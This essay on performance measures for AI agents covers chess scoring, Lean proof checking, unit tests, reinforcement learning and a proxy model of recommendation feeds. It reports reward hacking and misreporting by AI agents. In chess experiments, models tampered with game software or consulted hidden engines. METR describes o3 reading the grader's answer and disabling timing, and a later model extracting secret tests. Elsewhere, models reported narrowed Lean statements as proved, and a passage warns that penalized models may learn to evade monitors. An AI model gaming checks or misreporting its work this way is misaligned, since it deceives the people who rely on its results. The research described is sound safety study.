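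Unlike Klondike, chess can't go on forever. A game ends in a draw once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a pawn move or a capture. The 16 pawns can make at most 96 moves, and there are only 30 pieces to capture, so the count can restart at most 126 times. That gives at most 127 stretches of 75 moves, so no game can last longer than 9,525 moves by each player. A chess program therefore needs no extra rule for when to count a game as lost.

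Suppose a chess program receives a position and returns a legal move. It can do nothing except change the position on the board and use some computing time. If its owner wants only good results, the results of its games are a complete measure of its performance.

The game's score wouldn't be a complete measure for every owner. A parent who gets a chess program for a six-year-old may want close games that the child sometimes wins. The program's legal moves alone can affect this, but the score leaves it out.

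Language models can be confined to the board in the same way. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played each other, with 40 games per pair. On every turn a model received the position and the earlier moves as text and had to reply with one move, without using tools. After an illegal move it got up to three more tries, and a fourth failure lost the game. The models could write whatever they liked, but they could win only by naming good legal moves.

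### Evaluations are estimates

Chess engines also give scores to positions in the middle of a game. The simplest method is to count 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then compare the two sides' totals. An engine needs these scores because it can't search every line of play to the end. It looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best one if the opponent also plays well.

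The evaluation estimates the performance measure but doesn't replace it. If the measure were the count of pieces, a program would be right to take a queen even if it got checkmated on the next move. Because the measure is the result of the game, that capture is a mistake, and the programmers can see from the loss that the evaluation needs work. Yan and colleagues treated the Windows points for solitaire the same way.

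Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so with perfect play by both sides every position is worth exactly 1, ½ or 0. An evaluation of 0.6 reflects uncertainty about how the players will continue. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked their models by game results alone. They used evaluations from Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, only to estimate each side's chance of winning as the game went on. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game.

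A chess program that evaluates positions badly loses games, so the problem shows up in its results. An error in the performance measure is harder to notice, because the program can score well on it while doing something its owner doesn't want.

### What a draw is worth

The half point is an exchange rate. Suppose a player can choose between two lines of play. Line A is solid, winning 30% of the time, drawing 60% and losing 10%. Line B is risky, winning 45%, drawing 10% and losing 45%. The expected scores are:

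A: 0.30 + 0.60 × ½ = 0.60

B: 0.45 + 0.10 × ½ = 0.50

Now suppose the player is in the last round of a tournament, needs a win to take first place, and doesn't care about finishing second. A draw is then worth no more than a loss, so the player should choose B, which wins 45% of the time instead of 30%.

If a draw is worth d, line A is worth 0.30 + 0.60d and line B is worth 0.45 + 0.10d. The two are equal when d = 0.3.

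| What a draw is worth | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only a win will do) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| ⅓ (3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, as in soccer) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ½ (the usual chess score) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 (a draw is enough) | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Any value of d between 0 and 1 ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, so changing d within that range can affect only comparisons that involve gambles. A programmer can find a player's d by asking the player what chance of winning, with a loss otherwise, would be as good as a sure draw.

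*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected score on one while lowering it on the other. It proves that, with a large enough set of policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score. A set is large enough, roughly, if an agent can vary its behavior slightly in every possible direction. On a finite set of policies, however, there is always a nontrivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in a corrected version of the theorem.

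If the only options were a certain win, a certain draw and a certain loss, a chess program that valued a draw at 0.3 would make the same choices as an owner who valued it at 0.5 (with a win worth 1 and a loss 0). Once the program can choose among lines with any mixture of risks, it will sometimes pick one that the owner considers worse. For example, it would prefer a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing to a certain draw.

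In the last round, the player wants first place, and the points from one game are only a proxy for it. A programmer could instead score the whole tournament, with 1 for finishing first and 0 for anything else, and let the program work out what a draw is worth in each round. The program would then have to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, because an evaluation of 0.60 could mean line A or a line that wins 60% of the time and loses 40%.

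The usual score is also useful because the two players' points always add up to 1, so one player can gain only if the other loses the same amount. With 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, a decisive game gives out 3 points and a draw only 2. Two players who meet twice could then agree to win one game each and get 3 points apiece, instead of the 2 they would get from two draws. Under the usual score they would get 1 point each either way. FIDE lets organizers set a different score for their events, so they can discourage draws if they accept that players may gain by trading wins.

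### Beyond the board

Russell and Norvig consider a chess machine intelligent enough to act beyond the board. It might hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent was thinking. It might also take over other computers to get more processing power. They argue that none of this would be unintelligent or insane, because it follows logically from making winning the machine's only objective. Ruy López had a similar idea in a chess book from 1561, where he advised players to place the board so that the sun shone in the opponent's eyes.

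As with the vacuum cleaner that gains an arm, the measure and the owner's wishes are the same as before. What has changed is the set of things the agent can affect:

| | Legal moves only | Able to act beyond the board |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner cares about | The result, the opponent's safety, other people's computers | The same |
| What the agent can affect | The result | The result, the opponent's safety, other people's computers |
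| What the measure includes | The result | The result |
| Omitted attributes | None | The opponent's safety, other people's computers |

Human players have always been able to act off the board, so FIDE doesn't rely on the score alone. Its Laws forbid players to use notes, take advice or distract their opponents. A player found carrying an unapproved electronic device normally loses the game. The arbiter, who supervises play, can have players searched, deduct points or expel them. The Laws also contain a catch-all rule against bringing the game into disrepute.

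These rules are much less exact than the rules for moving the pieces. According to the preface to the Laws, the Laws cannot cover every situation, and too much detail might keep an arbiter from reaching a fair decision. Chess between people therefore depends on human judgment for much of what happens off the board, even though the score for play on the board is exact.

A designer could try to replace the arbiter with penalties for blackmail, bribery and so on, but Russell and Norvig think it is impossible to anticipate all the ways a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave. In a laboratory, designers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again, but this doesn't work once a capable system is acting in the world. The alternative is to limit what the machine can do, which makes the short measure complete again but also rules out any useful work away from the board.

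An agent's ability to act beyond the board is sometimes welcome. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which measures how agents improve through experience, describes two games that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played against Stockfish at skill level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20. In the first, the model chose each move itself, left a pawn undefended and lost. In the later game, it used a chess engine it had written and saved in its tool library. The engine chose every move and gave checkmate on move 42, for a result of 1. That result is a success for somebody who wants wins or wants to know whether the model can build useful tools, but it is no evidence of how well the model itself plays chess.

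### The Palisade experiment

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether language models playing chess would act outside the game. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black against the chess engine Stockfish and entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to other parts of the computer. Some interfered with the software running the game or got their moves from an engine instead of choosing them.

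Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* explains the hypothesis that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning might be more likely than earlier models to get around obstacles "even when humans would prefer they didn't". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between January 10 and February 13. According to *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. These figures count attempts, not wins. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, cheated only when the researchers' prompts encouraged it, which fits the hypothesis. Palisade Research later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect.

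One objection is that the wording and the setting invited this behavior. The researchers told the models to win and gave them an opponent they couldn't beat by playing chess, along with access to a command line. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". A person given the same instruction in a computer security class might reasonably conclude that breaking into the game was the exercise.

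Palisade's hypothesis partly answers this, because it concerns what people would prefer rather than what they explicitly forbid. Someone who asks for a game of chess usually wants a game of chess, and wouldn't think to add that the opponent's software is off limits. But the experiment can't show whether a model knew this and went ahead anyway, or misread the request. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, a follow-up by other researchers that adapted Palisade's setup, says it is unclear why models do this and lists ambiguous instructions among the harmless explanations.

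The objection may excuse o1-preview, but it doesn't refute Russell and Norvig's argument about the performance measure. If o1-preview correctly interpreted the instruction as allowing a win by any means, then the instruction omitted something that most people who set up a chess game care about. Coding agents that exploit flaws in software tests raise the same question of what the person who set the task wanted.

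### Changing one sentence

Results from 2026 show how much the wording matters. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine had published that September. The agent plays against Stockfish but isn't told what its opponent is, and it can access a second chess engine on the same computer. A game counts as cheating if the agent asks that second engine to search for a move.

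Valentine's prompt described the test as measuring the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed only this sentence, to say that the test was about "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to 0%. Each rate comes from only 20 games, so the exact values are uncertain. A model that cheats in 10% of games on average would still have about a 12% chance of not cheating in any of 20 games.

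Phan and colleagues think the original sentence set an obviously impossible task and left the agent unsure what people expected of it. Their explanation supports the objection to the Palisade test, where the opponent was also too strong for the models to beat. But it doesn't explain everything, because Astra still used the engine in three of 20 games after the change, and it was told in both versions of the prompt that the test was about its ability to play chess.

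Phan and colleagues also designed their own test, in which winning honestly looks possible. The agent starts a game of chess or Go from a favorable position, against another model. A configuration file reveals how to reach an engine, and asking the engine for help counts as cheating. The rates for the two games together ranged from none to all:

| Agent | Games with cheating |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |
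| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |

All nine agents had the same task and the same opportunity, so the instruction to win can't explain these differences. Russell and Norvig's argument is about a machine whose only objective is to win. Language models also learn from their training what people usually mean by such a request, and some of them apply that knowledge here. That makes an incomplete instruction less dangerous, but how much less depends on the model and can also depend on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro never used the engine, yet it cheated in every episode of several other tests in the same benchmark, including one in which it had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken.

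The researchers then added "Don't cheat!" to the chess prompt. Like FIDE's rule about disrepute, this reminder covers many actions without listing any and relies on the player to know which ones count. With it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never used the engine, but Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. Gemini still cheated in 73% of games when told to solve the problem itself and submit its own work.

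The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often the model cheats. With its developer's own software, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in half of the board games. With a general-purpose alternative, its rate rose to 94%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 25% to 57.5%. A designer who has tested a model in one setup therefore can't assume that it won't cheat in another, even if the score for winning is the same.

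## Machine-checked proofs and tested programs: exact checks of a stated goal

The rules of chess settle whether a move is legal, and a proof assistant can settle just as strictly whether a step in a mathematical proof is valid. Somebody writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Lean, which many mathematicians use, is also a programming language, so it can check proofs about software too. If S is the formal statement of a theorem and p is a proposed proof, the measure is:

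score = 1 if the kernel accepts p as a proof of S, and 0 otherwise

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks proofs. As Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, users need to trust the kernel but not the proofs they give it. A person, a search program or a language model can find a proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

This measure is as exact as a calculator's, and anyone can repeat the check. But S has to express the theorem the mathematician has in mind, and Lean cannot check that. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a valid proof doesn't show that the statement is the intended one.

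### Statements that miss the theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project, in which mathematicians learn Lean, gives a formal version that goes wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup>

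Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake, because no proof of a false statement would compile.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Suppose somebody stating Fermat's Last Theorem correctly requires a, b and c to be positive, but writes "for some n ≥ 3" instead of "for every n ≥ 3". If c is no bigger than a or b, then a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> is always larger than c<sup>n</sup>. If c is bigger than both, (a/c)<sup>n</sup> + (b/c)<sup>n</sup> shrinks as n grows, so it can equal 1 for at most one n, and the weaker statement must hold for n = 3 or n = 4. Lean would accept this short argument, and a careless reader might think it proved the full theorem.

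Lean code doesn't always prove what its paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

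Language models sometimes narrow a statement themselves. In *KAPPA*, Wang (2026) had a model use Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers, and some of the statements the model reported as proved were narrower than those in the papers. Wang's software reduces this risk by comparing each formal statement with the paper before any agent tries to prove it, and by recording a fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the statement. In three published papers, the software found the errors that the journals' corrections had identified.

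Some statements are also very long once they include their definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and it considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

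### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read the proof in that time, but certifying it didn't require anyone to, because Lean checks each step by computer.

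What people did have to read was the statement. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, already contained one. In ordinary notation it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely related to the primes. Mathematicians already knew that the function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the hypothesis is about the other zeros. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported this formal statement well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the proof.

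Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published many of the checks. Together with the communities' statement, they covered these risks:

| What could have gone wrong | What people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same exported proof |
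| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools matched its theorem with Mathlib's |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Somebody altered the library's definitions | All 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies exactly |
| The kernel has a bug | Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof |

The last risk was a serious concern in 2026. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Some people feared that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a flaw instead of proving it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical because he hasn't seen an agent try it without being asked to. The Lean manual is more cautious and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs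 with code written to deceive.

Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so Breitner made another version in a different programming language. Some trust is still needed, but an error would now have to get past several different programs.

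### What the kernel doesn't score

The kernel gives a one-page proof and a 17-million-line proof the same score. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians usually also want to understand why it is true and use the ideas elsewhere. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. An AI system can affect how much people learn from its proofs, so clarity is an omitted attribute for these mathematicians.

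Libraries of proofs raise similar concerns, because a kernel can reject an invalid proof but not a badly organized library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into formal language on a large scale, but object to calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

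Proofs about software can leave things out too. In *Lean*, a 2026 talk, de Moura describes how an AI model translated the compression program zlib into Lean and proved this for any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This guarantees that the user gets the original data back, but not that the compressed file is any smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation.

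People can write much longer specifications when the stakes justify the work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing what the code should do and how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines. Reviewing them is a big job, but the proof is about 250 times longer.

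### Tests in place of proofs

Most software has no proof. Programmers usually check it with unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One set of tests for a function that cuts pieces out of text without splitting an emoji contains 26 cases, but there is no limit to the number of texts a user might give the function.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how well such tests predict human judgment in *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, which the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed them 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

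METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could go into the project as they stood. They recorded five kinds of problem:

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
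| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests distinguished fairly well between code that worked and code that didn't, but they were almost no use for detecting the other four problems. These percentages are very rough because only four solutions passed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so the same code might have been good enough for a small personal project.

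A larger follow-up used maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of those changes.

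METR therefore adjusted its results so that a 68% acceptance rate counted as 100%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to solve the original problem.

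If the maintainers' own standard replaced tests, there might still be no single ranking for a measure to match, because experienced maintainers approved only 68% of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

Tests also sometimes reject correct solutions. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason. METR had checked 27 problems for this flaw and found it in only one.

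The models in METR's comparison had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models are far more capable, but a related gap remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. These tasks were of a different kind from METR's, so the result doesn't show how many of the newest models' code changes a maintainer would accept.

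### Raising the score without doing the task

An agent can also get a high score by interfering with the tests. METR describes several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program calculated the correct answer, then ran o3's program and timed it. o3's program found the answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the feature that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

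METR found behavior like this in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 did it every time. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

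o3 could tell that its plan for the graphics chip went against the user's intention. After it had produced the plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed that intention, and it answered "no" every time. The boat-racing agent that circled around its targets, by contrast, knew nothing about what its designers wanted. On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

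In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

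Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR warned in 2025 that a fall in obvious cheating would need careful checking. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fix them.

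### Training on automatic checks

Developers use automatic checks to train models as well as to test them. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem 16 times, and four attempts pass the tests. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. In one common method, training makes each passing attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and that problem contributes nothing to training.

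No person has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat this process a huge number of times. It works best where checking is much easier than solving, as in mathematics. It is poorly suited to choosing a research direction, because finding out whether the choice was good can take years, and experts may still disagree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this kind of training has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

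Results from November 2026 fit this explanation. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid gains in the capabilities models need for AI research and development. But models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

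Where no automatic check exists, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model grade each attempt against it. METR's list of five problems could serve as one. METR rejected any solution with even one of the problems, but training rubrics often use a point total, so someone has to choose how much each criterion counts.

For example, suppose change A lacks only documentation and tests, while change B lacks only a working main function. If a working main function is worth 60 points and each of the other four criteria is worth 10, A scores 80 and B scores 40. If all five are worth 20 points, A scores 60 and B scores 80, so changing only the weights puts code that doesn't work ahead of code that does.

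How well a rubric works also depends on its grader. METR notes that a model could learn to convince the grader that its answer is good, much as o3 learned to fool scoring programs. Graders are also still weak in some subjects. When METR had models score philosophical arguments in 2026, the models did worse than people.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that a model trained on a measure will try to maximize it. In his account, the training process uses reward to change the model, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. The resulting model need not have reward as a goal, or even have any concept of it.

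Training a model on a correct performance measure doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue that measure. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to fix the problem described, to make the tests pass by any means, or to imitate code that has passed before. As long as all three earn the same reward in training, the reward gives no reason to expect one more than another. They lead to different behavior later, for instance when the model gets permission to edit the tests.

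The same argument makes a faulty measure somewhat less alarming. If a model never finds a flaw in the tests during training, training can't reinforce exploiting it. But once the model finds the flaw, each success makes it more likely to exploit the flaw again. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, and takes its cheating as evidence that cheating had been rewarded in training. That fits Turner's account, in which training leaves behind habits. It would also fit a model that had come to care about high scores for their own sake, and METR's results don't settle which explanation is right.

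Turner's objection is about the goals a model learns, but a correct measure can be useful whatever those goals are. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof from their agents only if Lean's kernel verifies it against a specification that people have approved. A sound kernel would reject a false theorem even from an agent whose only goal was to please its users, or from one with no goals at all. A test suite offers much less protection, because wrong code can pass it.

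## A recommendation feed: what happens to attributes left out of the measure

The unit tests in METR's study didn't cover documentation, and the agent mostly neglected it. An agent can also actively reduce an omitted attribute if doing so helps raise its score. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the many variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

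Social media feeds offer a way to check this remark against evidence. A ranking program only selects and orders the posts each user sees, but this affects what people read, how they feel and what they think of each other. The company can count clicks and minutes exactly, but it has no comparable measure of whether the minutes were well spent.

### A model of omission

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives mathematical conditions under which an omission does harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>L</sub>), one for each attribute the principal cares about. The state's value to the principal is the utility U(s), which rises whenever any attribute rises. The agent receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them.

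The attributes share a limited resource, such as money or users' attention. A state is possible only if g(s) ≤ 0, where g rises with every attribute. Once the resource has run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b<sub>i</sub>.

The agent changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. The model includes no assumptions about how the agent does this, so the results don't depend on whether the agent is a neural network or a few hand-written rules.

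### Four attributes of a feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed whose designer cares about ad revenue (a), the quality of users' engagement (q), the diversity of the content (d) and the well-being of the community (w). Utility is the sum of the four, and the limit applies to the sum of their squares:

U = a + q + d + w

a² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100

The limit represents users' finite attention and screen space. Because the attributes' values are squared, each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the one before. Going from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit of the resource, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

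The model requires every reduction in an attribute to free some of the resource, but squaring violates this below zero. Lowering well-being from 0 to −3 would use some of the resource, because (−3)² is 9. The calculations below therefore give every attribute a minimum of 0.

Ad revenue is easy to measure. Quality and diversity take more work, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer therefore settles for the proxy a + q. Suppose the feed starts out in chronological order, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or quality, at (1, 1, 7, 7). If the agent raises a and q together and lowers d and w together, the feed passes through these states:

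| a and q, each | d and w, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

No possible state has a utility above 20, so for a while raising the incomplete proxy does exactly what the designer wants. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, so a designer who watched only the proxy would still see progress. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains only 0.14, while diversity and well-being lose a point each.

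The final utility depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. If the proxy is the sum of J attributes, the agent raises each of those to 10/√J and lowers the others to 0, so utility ends at 10√J. That is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Utility starts at 16, so a proxy with three attributes still increases it, even though the agent lowers the fourth to 0.

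All this assumes the designer cares about all four attributes. If a company cared only about ad revenue, a measure of ad revenue would be complete, and the company's users would bear the losses.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 says where the omitted attributes end up. If the proxy is continuous and the state settles down to some final state s*, then for every omitted attribute k:

s*<sub>k</sub> = b<sub>k</sub>

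The feed shows how the proof works. Suppose the agent stopped at (7, 7, 1, 1). Lowering well-being from 1 to 0.9 would free 0.19 units of the resource, enough to raise ad revenue from 7 to about 7.014. The proxy would rise by 0.014, so the agent can't have finished. Utility would fall by 0.086, but the agent has no information about that loss. The same argument applies as long as any omitted attribute is above its floor.

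Sitting at a floor isn't necessarily a disaster, as the three-attribute proxy shows. Theorem 2 is about how bad things can get. For any level of utility u, take the set of possible states that are at least that good:

{s : g(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The theorem's condition is that this set is compact for every u, which here means that it includes its own boundary and that every attribute stays within finite limits. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Under that condition, completely optimizing any continuous, increasing proxy that omits an attribute brings utility down to any given level or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level and proxy. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, the agent can push some incomplete proxy as high as it will go while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

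Illustrating this takes a different example, because the feed's floors are at 0. Suppose a world has two attributes, x and y, with a utility of x + y and the limit e<sup>x</sup> + e<sup>y</sup> ≤ 2. The best state is x = y = 0, where utility is 0. If the proxy includes only x, the agent drives y to its floor to raise x, which can never exceed about 0.69. The loss in y is limited only by the floor, so utility ends at about −9.3 with a floor of −10 and at about −999.3 with a floor of −1,000.

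If the limit is instead x + y ≤ 0, the agent can raise x forever while y falls by the same amount, and utility stays at 0. Omitting y needn't do any harm here, because each unit of y lost allows one more unit of x, which the principal values equally. Theorem 2 depends on such trades getting worse as they continue. They usually do, since the tenth ad on a page is likely to earn less than the first, and losing the only independent news source left in a feed is worse than losing one of fifty.

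### When an omission does little harm

The proof of Theorem 1 works only if lowering the omitted attribute frees something the agent can use. Suppose users want text that is easy to read, and a clear font takes up no more room than a bad one. A program that maximizes ad revenue then gains nothing by making the text illegible. Because the measure leaves out legibility, the program could reduce it by accident, but it has no reason to keep reducing it to the minimum. This is one reason for the word "often" in Russell's remark.

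A high floor also limits the damage. If diversity and well-being can't fall below 4, the agent stops with a and q at about 5.83 each, and utility ends at 19.7, close to the maximum. Some floors come from circumstances; for example, users may leave a feed that becomes unbearable. A company can also impose a floor, such as a minimum share of posts from new sources, but it then has to measure an attribute it left out because it was hard to measure.

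The third way to avoid harm is to stop early. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the proxy stands at 10, and the designer can't tell from that number that utility has peaked. A weak agent may stop in time because it can't raise the proxy any further. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result in a different model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy brings about a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But for any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit improves on present conditions if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

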